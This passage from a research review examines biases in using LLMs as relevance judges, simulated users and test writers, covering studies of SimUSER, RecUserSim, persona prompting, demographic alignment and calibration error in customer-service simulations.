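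The grades themselves are better evidence, though they come from only one writer and one judge. Balog and colleagues assumed that rewriting kept each passage's relevance, which Dai and others had checked with people in their own study. The LLM in Balog and colleagues' study only rewrote existing passages, so the result may not apply to pages that an LLM writes from scratch. Length could also explain why studies disagree. The judges that Yu and colleagues tested gave lower grades to summaries, so an LLM that shortens passages could seem biased against its own text. A clearer test would put human and LLM versions of equal length and relevance in the same result list, since a slight preference matters most when the two compete for the same place.

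## LLM agents as evaluators: how they are built and where bias enters

An LLM agent's score is harder to check than an LLM judge's grade. A person can check the grade by reading the document, but the agent's score comes from a series of steps, each of which depends on the ones before. For example, a simulated film viewer's profile, memory and response to the first page of recommendations all affect whether it opens the second. An error in any of these can change the final score, and the score alone doesn't show where the error occurred.

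In evaluation, an agent may simulate a user, gather evidence before judging a system, or write the test questions. Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Information Seeking*, found that user simulators rose from 13.3% of papers on agents in recommendation in 2024 (roughly 4 papers) to 24.7% in 2025 (roughly 23).

Agents that gather evidence are closer to LLM judges. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) describes judges that assess how a system carried out a whole task, not just its final output. Such a judge could check whether a shopping assistant actually compared prices. But if the judge uses a search engine to look things up, the engine's ranking affects the verdict. A small shop's claims may appear unsupported because its pages rank low.

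### From a single prompt to a simulated user

An early simulator, iEvaLM, used a single prompt to give a model a target item and have it chat with a conversational recommender, which makes recommendations through dialogue. RecAgent added a three-level memory modelled on human memory, and Agent4Rec stored the agent's feelings about items as well as the facts of each interaction.

Two systems from 2025 show how much more elaborate simulated users have become. *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) simulates people browsing pages of films, books or games. *RecUserSim* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) simulates people asking a conversational system where to eat.

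| Step | SimUSER | RecUserSim |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Inferred from a real user's ratings | Random draw from lists of traits |
| Memory | Past ratings and a graph linking users and items | Profile, conversation so far and new preferences |
| Input | Four items per page, with captions for their pictures | The recommender's latest message |
| Action | Watch or skip, then click, change page or exit | Request, clarify, give feedback, ask for details or end |
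| Rating | 1 to 5 per item, plus satisfaction on exit | Separate scores for language, action and recommendation |
| System score | Averages over agents | Averages over conversations |

### Building the profile

Suppose SimUSER has to imitate someone who gives films an average of 3.9 out of 5 on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. It picks 50 films at random from this person's history and has an LLM summarise their tastes. The LLM then proposes five personas, each with an age, an occupation and a personality. For each persona *p*, it predicts ratings for some of the person's own films and for some films from other people's histories. SimUSER keeps the persona with the highest score:

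$$s(p) = \sum_{\text{own films}} \hat r(p) - \sum_{\text{others' films}} \hat r(p)$$

The same model generates the personas and scores them, so the highest-scoring persona is the one whose tastes best fit the films under the model's own assumptions. If the model associates romantic comedies with young women, it may represent an older man who loves them as a young woman, and the invented details can then influence later answers.

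SimUSER also labels each agent's pickiness by its average rating. Agents are "not picky" at 4.5 or more, "extremely picky" below 3.5, and "moderately picky" in between, as this agent is with its average of 3.9. But people mostly rate films they chose to watch. Their average is a poor guide to how they would respond to films a system chose for them, so the label may make agents too easy to please. Logs also contain little about people who left the service early, perhaps because it served them badly.

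RecUserSim draws traits from lists that its developers wrote, in proportions they set in advance, so it doesn't need logs. A group missing from the lists will never appear in the evaluation. An LLM then corrects profiles that seem contradictory, such as that of a person who dislikes spicy food but prefers Sichuan cuisine. Yet Sichuan cooking includes mild dishes, and some real people have those tastes. Correcting such profiles may make the simulated population more stereotyped than the real one.

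A detailed profile may also contain little that predicts behaviour. In *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models*, Wanyan, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, profiles made by several methods and asked it to pick the three films a MovieLens user had watched from a list of ten. Random picks would find 30% of them. The model found about 27% with RecAgent's or Agent4Rec's profiles and 40% with the researchers' own. GPT-5.1 found 37% with RecAgent's profiles, 32% with Agent4Rec's and 37% with the researchers' own, so a stronger model improved the results for only some of the profiles. RecAgent's and Agent4Rec's profiles worked much better on Amazon books, where GPT-4o-mini scored 59% with each. The experiment left out the agents' memories, so the complete simulators might do better.

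Popularity was a better clue than any of these profiles. Given only each film's popularity and no profile, the agent found 49% of the watched films. A simulated user can therefore pass this kind of test without any information about the person it is supposed to represent. When the researchers chose unwatched films with similar popularity and ratings to the watched ones, the figure fell to 40%.

### Memory and leaked answers

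SimUSER next loads the person's past ratings into memory as short sentences. When a film appears, the agent retrieves five relevant memories and three similar films from its graph. It also reads a caption that GPT-4o wrote from the film's poster.

LLM agents rate unfamiliar films less accurately. Bougie and Watanabe selected films whose genre the LLM couldn't identify and found that rating errors rose for every simulator they tested, though least for SimUSER. This could be unfair to the makers of obscure films, but the reported error measure doesn't show direction, so we can't tell whether the agents rated those films too low or too high.

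Memory and prompts can also reveal the answer. iEvaLM's simulated user knows the item that the recommender is supposed to find, and may name it or describe it too precisely. *Snippet-based Conversational Recommender System* (2024) also builds each user around a chosen item, but includes a guideline against revealing it. Its simulated users always want an item that exists and has good reviews, so the evaluation never tests how a system treats users when it has nothing suitable for them.

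Leakage can reverse a comparison if the weaker system triggers more leaks. Suppose system A finds the target in 30% of conversations without leaks and system B in 40%, while both always find it after a leak. If A asks more questions and so triggers leaks in half its conversations, while B triggers them in a tenth, A will score 65% and B 46%.

SimUSER reduces the risk by splitting the data by time and keeping test interactions out of its graph. This can't remove anything the LLM learned about MovieLens in pretraining.

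Nair, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, studied a different leak, in which simulated users repeat titles from their own histories. They used entropy to measure the variety of films that 100 simulated users mentioned. Entropy is higher when mentions are spread over more kinds of film. With full histories in the prompt, entropy was 6.415, and the simulators repeated titles in almost all the responses the researchers checked. With short summaries that named no films, the simulators stopped copying titles and entropy rose to 9.269, close to the human figure of 10.067. However, the paper also gives 9.269 as the result of its complete method, which rewrites the prompts as well, so the summaries may account for only part of the increase.

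### Accepting too many recommendations

After the agent reads the page, SimUSER prompts it to choose whether to watch or skip each film. SimUSER then checks the answer against the persona and, if the two conflict, retrieves more memories and prompts the agent again. SimUSER includes a pickiness label because LLMs tend to be positive about whatever a system offers them.

Nair and colleagues cite earlier research in which simulators accepted most film recommendations, while real users rejected nearly half. They didn't measure these rates again. Their new evidence concerns opinions about films the simulated user has supposedly watched. They sorted these opinions into negative, neutral and positive and calculated the entropy:

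$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log p_i$$

Here *p_i* is the share of opinions in each class. Real Amazon reviews had an entropy of 1.277. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored exactly 0 with every prompting method, so all their opinions fell into one class, which the researchers interpret as severe positive bias. But Llama-3.3-70B scored 1.363 before any optimisation, so the problem depends on the model. The GPT models in this test were several years old.

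An LLM then criticised the simulators' answers and rewrote their prompts, in three rounds. This brought Llama's entropy to 1.274, almost the same as the human figure. It is much less clear whether the new prompts make acceptance more realistic. In the yes-or-no preference test, the simulator receives the rating it gave a film and must answer whether it liked the film. The rewritten prompt adds that 3.5 or more counts as liking, so the simulator only has to compare two numbers. Even then, the correlation with human ratings fell slightly, from 0.731 before optimisation to 0.726.

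In a further test, the researchers tell the simulator that it dislikes a recommendation and automatically grade how well it explains why. This test can't show how often the simulator would reject a recommendation without being told it dislikes it. The researchers compared the automatic grades with human grades on only ten responses, and the correlation of 0.48 was not significant (p = 0.16).

SimUSER's agents were more selective. When half the films on a list came from the user's history, the agents picked about 76% of those and, judging by the reported precision, just under a fifth of the others. In another test, they accepted only about 4% of unsuitable recommendations, but these were easy to reject because they came from replies to unrelated requests. With items that real users had seen and ignored, the agents' choices became about 5% less consistent with people's.

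Like inflated grades, excessive acceptance matters most when it affects some systems more than others. Suppose people accept 60% of system A's recommendations and 40% of B's. If a simulator turns half of all rejections into acceptances, the acceptance rates become 80% and 70%, so A still wins, but by a smaller margin. But if B recommends famous films and the simulator is biased towards accepting those, it might turn three quarters of B's rejections into acceptances and only a quarter of A's. B would then win by 85% to 70%.

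Common accuracy measures can hide this positivity. Wanyan and colleagues found that agents without a generated profile gave Amazon books almost only ratings of 3 to 5. These agents had a typical error per book (root mean squared error) of 1.01, lower than the 1.15 of agents with Agent4Rec's profiles. But their distribution of ratings was further from that of humans, with a divergence of 0.28 compared with 0.18. A developer who picks a simulator by its error per item may therefore choose one that rarely gives low ratings.

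### From one session to a system score

After watching a film, the SimUSER agent rates it, describes its feelings and stores both in memory. The agent then estimates its satisfaction, tiredness and emotion before deciding whether to continue. If it wants to leave, it may first have to consider the consequences. Bougie and Watanabe added this step partly to prevent premature exits, but real people do leave early, so the step could make agents stay longer than real users would.

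Small errors in patience have large effects. If a user moves on to another page with probability *q* each time, the expected number of pages is

$$E[N] = \frac{1}{1-q}$$

A person with a *q* of 0.70 visits 3.3 pages on average, and an agent with a *q* of 0.75 visits 4. An error of five percentage points in *q* therefore makes the average session 20% longer. If the person's *q* is 0.90 and the agent's is 0.95, the same error doubles the length.

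Memory can also reinforce early mistakes. When Bougie and Watanabe showed 50 agents only action and horror films, the agents began to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages. The researchers see this as mimicking the human tendency to like what is familiar, but they didn't compare the size of the effect with real users' behaviour. RecUserSim has a similar loop. If the agent strongly likes a recommendation outside its known tastes, the program records a new preference. If the real user would have rejected that recommendation, the mistaken preference can lead the agent to accept more like it.

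When the agent leaves, SimUSER averages its behaviour with that of the other agents. The results for five MovieLens recommenders were:

| Measure | Random | Most popular | Matrix factorisation | MultVAE | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share viewed | 0.301 | 0.395 | 0.461 | 0.514 | 0.557 |
| Likes per agent | 3.12 | 4.08 | 5.91 | 5.38 | 5.45 |
| Share liked | 0.252 | 0.372 | 0.443 | 0.455 | 0.448 |
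| Exit page | 2.85 | 2.90 | 3.05 | 3.18 | 3.29 |
| Satisfaction | 2.66 | 3.32 | 3.65 | 3.78 | 3.92 |

The random and most-popular lists came last on all five measures, as they should, but the top method varied by measure. The older matrix factorisation method received the most likes, MultVAE had the highest share of likes, and LightGCN led on the other three measures.

SimUSER may also have favoured LightGCN. LightGCN's nDCG@10 was 0.197 higher than matrix factorisation's on ordinary offline data, but 0.252 higher with SimUSER's simulated responses. LightGCN learns from a graph of users and items, and SimUSER's agents consult such a graph when they rate films. This shared use of a graph could produce system unfairness much as a shared language model does, although the experiment didn't test this explanation.

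If a one-step LLM judge wrongly rejects a film, it at least gives the film the same label for every system that returns it. An agent might accept the film from one system and reject it from another because of what each system showed it earlier. It might also leave before reaching a system's best recommendations. Running 1,000 agents averages out random choices, but it won't remove the errors they share if they all use the same model.

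### Checks against real users

SimUSER has some of the best validation among LLM agents that evaluate recommendations. Bougie and Watanabe compared its predictions with the results of 55 online A/B tests, which show different versions of a system to different groups of real users. The tests covered hundreds of thousands of food recommendations, and the main measure was the number of pages people visited. SimUSER's predictions correlated with the real results better than those of RecAgent or Agent4Rec.

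The researchers also used SimUSER to choose a recommender's settings. Online, people visited an average of 3.87 pages with those settings, 3.26 with settings chosen by nDCG@10 and 3.21 with the original system. Satisfaction also rose, from 3.82 to 4.09. This is good evidence that simulation can help developers improve engagement, but weaker evidence of fairness, since averages can rise while some users or restaurants lose out, and people may visit more pages because they can't find what they want.

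Chen, Feng and colleagues tested RecUserSim on two versions of Huawei's Celia Food Assistant. Six people graded 100 conversations from each version using the same criteria as the simulator. The table shows the graders' average scores beside those from RecUserSim running on GPT-4o.

| Quality | Demo: people | Demo: RecUserSim | Online: people | Online: RecUserSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 2.16 | 3.30 | 3.81 | 3.96 |
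| Language | 4.77 | 4.71 | 4.90 | 4.89 |
| Recommendation | 2.06 | 2.04 | 3.53 | 2.59 |

RecUserSim correctly rated the online version above the demo but underestimated the improvement. People scored the online version's recommendations 1.47 points higher than the demo's, while RecUserSim scored them 0.55 points higher. It rated the demo's actions too high and the online version's recommendations too low, so lowering all its scores wouldn't correct it. Getting the order right was also an easy test because there were only two versions.

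Other checks on these simulators rely on LLMs. GPT-4o rated SimUSER's behaviour as more human-like than its rivals', and RecUserSim's scores for actions correlated at 0.98 or more when it ran on different models. Neither result rules out errors that the models share. Passing the five tests in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (2024) doesn't validate a simulator either, since the paper describes them as necessary but not sufficient conditions.

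The largest comparison of LLM simulators with people is in customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 LLM simulators bring the same 165 airline and retail requests to the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent's task easier by volunteering more information and complaining less than people did. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

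The simulators' ratings were also too favourable, though not on every measure. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a short scale, but rated task success slightly lower. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to correct the differences they had found, some behaviours became more human, but overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

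The model chosen to simulate the user also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same retail agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A team that changes its simulator between two tests could mistake such a difference for an improvement in its product.

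They also compared simulated customers with people in the United States on 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. Success rates in simulation ranged from 0% to 100% across the levels and averaged 50%, close to the overall rate of 45.2% with people. At some levels the gap was larger, and the errors went in both directions. Tasks that always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while those that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. The match was also worse for some dialect groups than others.

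Part of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose them. They picked tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs, but a task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five about a third of the time. New runs of these tasks would probably succeed more often, even with the same simulated customer.

### Agents that write the test

An agent can bias an evaluation before any system answers. Developers sometimes have LLMs rewrite public test questions because models may have seen the originals in training. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Evaluation of Large Language Models from a Causal Perspective*, studied how this changes a test's bias. If *ε* is the original test's error in measuring a model's ability and *Δ* is the change in error that the new version introduces, then the new mean squared error is

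$$E[(\varepsilon+\Delta)^2] = E[\varepsilon^2] + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon,\Delta) + 2E[\varepsilon]E[\Delta] + E[\Delta^2]$$

The covariance is positive when the new errors tend to go in the same direction as the old ones. Suppose a test overrates a model by 5 points because the model has seen the questions. If the rewriting raises the score by another 3 points, the error grows to 8, but if it lowers the score by 3, the error shrinks to 2.

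The experiment used four open models, from the Mistral, Yi, Llama and Qwen families. Each rewrote multiple-choice questions with the aim of preserving their meaning, and the original answers remained the official ones. All four models then rated, from 1 to 10, their confidence that the official answer was still correct. If all four ratings were low, the researchers took this as a sign that the rewriting had damaged the question.

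They call the first problem data bias, meaning that question quality varies between subjects. Across the subjects of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a model's accuracy correlated at −0.38 to −0.47 with the rate of apparently damaged questions. Models seemed to write worse questions in subjects they knew less well. But the four models could also have doubted correct answers because the subject was hard for all of them. Asking them about the original questions would help separate the two explanations.

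Model bias means that a model writing test questions produces ones that suit its own strengths. As the writer rewrote a larger share of the test, there were more questions where it had high confidence in the official answer and all the other models had low confidence, especially when the writer was Llama or Yi. Questions where only the writer had low confidence stayed about as common as before. The researchers changed the share directly, so this is stronger evidence than the correlation between subjects. The writer gains an advantage because it is more likely than the other models to give the answer that the test counts as correct.

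Search evaluations could have the same problem when an LLM writes the queries. It may write clear, complete questions on subjects it knows well, while real searchers type fragments or use local names. A ranker built on the same model might then score well on the test without giving those searchers better results. The experiment used exam questions, so the size of this effect in search is unknown.

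## Personas: how the assumed user changes the answer

When two people re-judged the 2019 query on dysarthria and cerebral palsy, one imagined the searcher as a patient's relative and the other as a medical reader. Both are plausible, but a single label can suit only one. Personas seem like a remedy because a developer can describe the relative in one prompt and the medical reader in another, collect both labels, and check whether a ranker serves both people.

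Detailed personas can also expose faults that a generic simulated user misses. *SAGE* (Shea, Lu et al., 2025) tested a sales chatbot with simulated customers whose profiles included business details such as budget and authority to buy. These customers revealed an average of 38.6 distinct errors, compared with 29.0 without those details. An LLM listed the errors, with a precision of 0.73 measured against human experts. Conversations with real people revealed only 14.0, so a simulator can be good at finding faults without showing how often customers would encounter them.

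The risk is greater when a persona represents a group. The model may exaggerate how the group differs from others, or give one typical answer for a group whose members disagree. The persona text may also make the model stricter or more generous no matter whom it describes.

### Comparing personas with people

Ratings from real members of the groups can separate these problems. Let *H_a* and *H_b* be the average ratings that members of groups *a* and *b* give to the same texts, and let *M_a* and *M_b* be the model's averages with the matching personas. If the personas are faithful, then

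$$M_a - M_b \approx H_a - H_b$$

If the difference between the model's averages for two personas is in the right direction but too large, that suggests a stereotype. The difference leaves out any shift that both personas cause, but comparing each average with the model's average without a persona shows it.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) provides the data for this test. It had 23 open models rate the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets. People of known gender, age, race and education had already rated the same texts on five-point scales. The paper converts these scales to run from 0 to 1, so one step is 0.25. The table shows the difference between the paper's averages for two groups. "Base" models have had only pretraining, and "tuned" models have also had instruction tuning.

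| Task | Groups | People | Tuned models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black − White | +0.070 | +0.106 | +0.075 |
| | Asian − White | +0.015 | +0.036 | +0.039 |
| | Women − men | −0.003 | +0.043 | +0.018 |
| Politeness | Black − White | +0.029 | −0.048 | −0.032 |
| | Asian − White | −0.026 | −0.022 | −0.007 |
| | Women − men | −0.004 | −0.011 | +0.002 |
| Intimacy | Black − White | +0.043 | +0.047 | +0.019 |
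| | Asian − White | −0.030 | +0.018 | +0.008 |
| | Women − men | +0.029 | +0.014 | +0.008 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than White annotators, but the difference was 50% larger in tuned models' ratings with those personas. Women and men gave almost the same average ratings for offensiveness, yet the models rated comments as more offensive with a woman's persona. On politeness, the Black and White personas shifted the models' ratings in the wrong direction. Tuned models got the direction right in six of the nine rows, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about a quarter of the time. Some of the human differences are also small enough to be noise.

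Whether a persona seems to reproduce human ratings depends on what it is compared with. Occhipinti and colleagues count the Asian persona as a failure on politeness because it raised the tuned models' ratings by 0.029, while Asian annotators rated emails 0.027 below the overall average. But the White persona raised ratings by 0.051, so the Asian persona's ratings were 0.022 lower than the White persona's. That gap is close to the human difference, but a general rise in the models' ratings hid it.

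That general rise also determined whether a persona seemed to help. Without personas, the models' average politeness rating was 0.38, while people's was 0.58, so almost any increase brought the models closer to people. On offensiveness, higher ratings moved them further away, and the more a judge's ratings rose, the worse it tended to match the group (a correlation of −0.93). A better match after adding a persona therefore isn't enough to show that the model has captured the group's view.

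Averages can't reveal whether a persona flattens the disagreement within a group. For this, Occhipinti and colleagues compared whole distributions of ratings:

$$s = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left|P_k - Q_k\right|$$

*P_k* is the probability that the model puts on the lowest *k* ratings, and *Q_k* is the share of the group's ratings that fall there. A perfect match scores 1. In one example, four men and four women rated a comment about abortion laws. Two men chose the second-lowest rating and two chose the middle one. Two women chose the lowest rating, one chose the middle and one chose the highest. Both groups averaged 0.375. With a woman's persona, Llama 70B put 84% of its probability on the lowest rating and almost none on the top two, so it failed to represent the woman who found the comment very offensive. Its score was 0.67 for women and 0.91 for men.

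Eight people and one comment are too small a sample to prove much, but tuned models generally concentrated their answers. On a scale where 0 means that one rating gets all the probability and 1 means an even spread, tuned models averaged 0.27 and base models averaged 0.92. If a model nearly always gives the same answer for every member of a group, a developer can't use it to learn how many of them a result would fail.

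*The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues, 2025) provides data for another version of the test. Five models labeled 7,958 tweets as sexist or not, and their agreement with women's and men's labels was measured using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. If a male persona made a model judge more like men, its agreement with men should rise relative to its agreement with women.

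Each model had a female and a male persona, but these hardly moved it towards the group named in the prompt. They made the models better or worse at matching people in general, and in all ten cases agreement with women and agreement with men rose or fell together. The female persona raised GPT-4's agreement with men by 0.035, about three times as much as the male persona did. With the male persona, GPT-4o's agreement with men fell from 0.191 to 0.172. Without a persona, all the models agreed more with women than with men, by 0.033 to 0.044, and with personas the gap was still 0.035 to 0.044.

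### How much of people's disagreement a persona can explain

Even a perfect persona can reproduce only the differences that go with the traits it lists. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how large those differences are by using regression to divide the variation in human ratings into three parts:

$$R^2_{\text{persona}} = \frac{V_{\text{persona}}}{V_{\text{persona}} + V_{\text{text}} + V_{\text{rest}}}$$

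The variation in annotations has three parts. *V_persona* is the part that the annotators' recorded traits predict, *V_text* comes from differences between the texts, and *V_rest* is everything else. *V_persona* made up between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variation in most of the ten datasets, and 0.5% in one set of volunteers' ratings. But among American voters, such traits explained 71.9% of the variation in presidential vote.

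These percentages understate how much personas matter when two people disagree about the same text, because much of the variation comes from some texts being plainly worse than others. The last column of the table therefore leaves out this variation (*V_text*), using Hu and Collier's figures.

| Rating task | Persona | Text | Rest | Persona's share for the same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% | 2.5% |
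| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% | 4.1% |
| Irony | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% | 11.3% |
| Social acceptability | 9.7% | 33.5% | 56.8% | 14.6% |
| Toxicity | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% | 14.0% |

At least 85% of the disagreement over a given text therefore remains in all five tasks. The toxicity figure is among the highest partly because that dataset recorded people's attitudes and media habits as well as their demographics. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) cites a later study in which Orlikowski and others fine-tuned LLMs to imitate individual annotators and also found demographic traits insufficient.

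The regression could still miss differences that matter in search. It accounts for one group giving higher ratings than another overall, but not for groups preferring different texts. Suppose doctors grade a clinical page 3 and a plain-language page 1, while patients do the opposite. Both groups average 2, as do both pages, so the regression would find no effect of persona or text, even though the reader's group and the page together predict every grade. None of Hu and Collier's datasets contains relevance grades, so we don't know how much of the variation in those grades personas explain. It probably depends on the query, with expertise mattering a lot for medical questions and very little for an airport's location.

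In Hu and Collier's tests, adding annotators' traits to the prompt changed the average kappa of six models by −0.01 to +0.04, depending on the dataset. GPT-4's kappa rose from 0.12 to 0.20 on irony but fell from 0.24 to 0.20 on toxicity. These are 2023 models, but later results are also mixed. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), which includes tests on GPT-5.2, reports that persona prompts gave the most variable results, and often the worst, of the prompting methods it compared.

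Adding more traits to a persona doesn't necessarily bring a model's judgments closer to people's. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested every combination of the recorded traits on five tasks with five fairly small open models. Agreement with people usually peaked at one to three traits. On toxicity, Mistral's kappa was 0.276 with no persona and 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation. On politeness, most models did best without a persona, and adding race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252.

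The peak comes partly from how the researchers compared prompts. The toxicity data had eight traits, which make 56 sets of three but only one set of eight. The best of 56 prompts would probably beat a single prompt even if extra traits did no harm. This problem doesn't affect the fall in Llama's politeness score. Kamruzzaman and colleagues also found that the traits with the most influence on people's ratings weren't reliably the ones that helped the models, so developers may not be able to choose traits from human data alone.

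### Giving a judge a personality

Personas can describe temperament instead of a social group, for example by making a simulated user picky or a judge anxious. Chen, Fang and colleagues (December 2025) tested whether personality prompts reduce threshold priming. They used the "Big Five" traits from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They had an LLM write one prompt for a high level of each trait and one for a low level, then compared the ten resulting personalities with a default judge that had none.

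The researchers tested each model in eight set-ups, pairing each of four batch sizes with later passages of grade 1 or grade 2. In each, they measured the gap between the later passages' average grade after a poor opening and after an excellent one. The table shows in how many set-ups each personality had a smaller gap than the default judge.

| Personality | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
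| High agreeableness | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Low agreeableness | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| High conscientiousness | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Low conscientiousness | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| High extraversion | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Low extraversion | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| High neuroticism | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Low neuroticism | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| High openness | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Low openness | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Chen and colleagues recommend high openness and low neuroticism, among others, as stable remedies for priming. Low neuroticism helped in six of eight set-ups with every model, but high openness helped GPT-3.5 in only two. High agreeableness had the best possible result with both Llama models and the worst possible with GPT-3.5. Results also depended on the kind of query. With GPT-3.5, high neuroticism reduced priming in seven of eight set-ups for exploratory searches but in only two for searches where the user wanted a known item.

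The counts don't show how much priming fell, since a gap that shrinks by 0.01 counts as much as one that disappears. A smaller gap also isn't always an improvement, because a judge that gave every passage a 2 would show no priming but would be useless. The study didn't check whether the grades became more accurate, so some personalities may have reduced priming by making the model use fewer different grades.

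*Judging with Personality and Confidence*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, did compare judgments made under personality prompts with human labels, and a different trait worked best. Low agreeableness raised DeepSeek-v3's kappa from 0.275 to 0.308 on one collection and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.246 to 0.283 on part of the 2019 passages. In the earlier study, however, low agreeableness reduced priming in none of GPT-3.5's set-ups and only two of Llama-3-70B's. The two studies mostly used different models, but they provide no evidence that a single personality improves both consistency and accuracy.

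The low-agreeableness prompt tells the model to be blunt, sceptical and ready to point out flaws. Many LLM judges grade too generously, so the prompt may work simply by making them stricter. Comparing it with an instruction to grade strictly, with no mention of personality, would test this. If both worked equally well, the result would not depend on simulating a person.

If an LLM judge's labels change with the personality it is given, the developer's choice of personality can affect which system wins. That choice is arbitrary, because nothing in a query favors an agreeable judge over a blunt one. Choosing the personality whose labels best match the assessors' doesn't solve this, since labels can also match because the judge and the assessors share biases.

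*Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* measures how far adding a professional role to the UMBRELA prompt can move a ranking of systems. The roles included a fact-checker, a search-quality rater and an expert on the query's subject, and the tests ran six models on contests from 2020 and 2024. Rankings from the larger models mostly kept a tau of about 0.9 with the human ranking. But with Llama-3.1-8B, adding a role moved systems in the 2020 contest by an average of 5.2 places, and one system moved 32 places. With Llama-3.1-70B, the average was 0.8 places.

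The experiment also included personas unrelated to the query, such as a designer of nightclub interiors for a question about whether teachers should notify parents of state testing. If expertise made the labels better, these personas should have done worst. With GPT-4o on the 2020 contest, unrelated personas from one collection gave a tau of 0.952 with the human ranking, higher than personas matched to the query (0.917) or its subject (0.924). Unrelated personas from a second collection did slightly worse than matched ones. Only seven of the 472 combinations of system and persona in the 2020 contest moved the system in the same direction with all six models. Most of the movement therefore seems to come from how each model reacts to extra text, and much less from the point of view the persona describes.

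### The judge with no persona

Leaving out the persona is not neutral either, because a model without one still matches some people better than others. In Occhipinti and colleagues' data, such models matched White annotators better than Black annotators by an average of 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for tuned ones, on the distribution score where 1 is a perfect match. They also matched college graduates best. Some of this gap arises because fewer Black annotators rated each text, which makes their distribution rougher. When the researchers evened out the number of annotators, the gaps shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for tuned models.

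On offensiveness, the most contentious task, giving tuned models a Black persona lowered their match with Black annotators by a further 0.074, and giving them the persona of a Black woman lowered their match with Black women by 0.087. Developers who find that their judge represents a group badly therefore can't assume that naming the group in a persona will fix the problem.

Simulated users without personas have a similar problem, and the best evidence comes from customer service rather than search. Seshadri and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria chat with a GPT-4o retail agent. Each person did four of the 18 tasks, such as exchanging a skateboard for a shorter bamboo one. A task succeeded if the agent left the shop's database in exactly the right state and told the customer everything the task required. Participants were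 grouped by age and by dialect or country, with about 40 people in each group except older speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), of whom there were 22.

The simulated customer was also GPT-4o, and the researchers removed names and personality cues from its instructions. Its averages therefore show what a developer would get by simulating "the user" without specifying which kind of user. The calibration error in the table measures how much success rates with this customer differed from those with people.

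| Participants | Success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for AAVE speakers. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% compared with 33.4%. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

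The study can't show that dialect caused the gap, because all the AAVE speakers identified as Black and all the Standard American English speakers as White. The two groups' messages were also alike in length and politeness. The clearest difference was how often the agent took the right action with the wrong details, which it did in 39.0% of tasks for AAVE speakers and 25.2% for Standard American English speakers.

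### What the calibration error measures

To calculate the calibration error, Seshadri and colleagues sorted tasks into six levels by how often they succeeded in five simulated runs:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_i w_i\,\left|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{LLM}}\right|$$

Here *s_i* is the success rate at level *i*, with people or with the simulated customer, and *w_i* is the share of people's task attempts at that level.

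Two groups can have the same error even when the simulation overestimates the overall success rate of only one of them. Suppose there are two difficulty levels with equal weight, and the simulated customer succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If one group of people succeeds on 70% and 30%, its error is (10 + 10)/2 = 10 points. If another succeeds on 60% and 20%, its error is (20 + 0)/2 = 10 points. The simulation matches the first group's overall rate of 50% but overestimates the second group's rate of 40% by 10 points.

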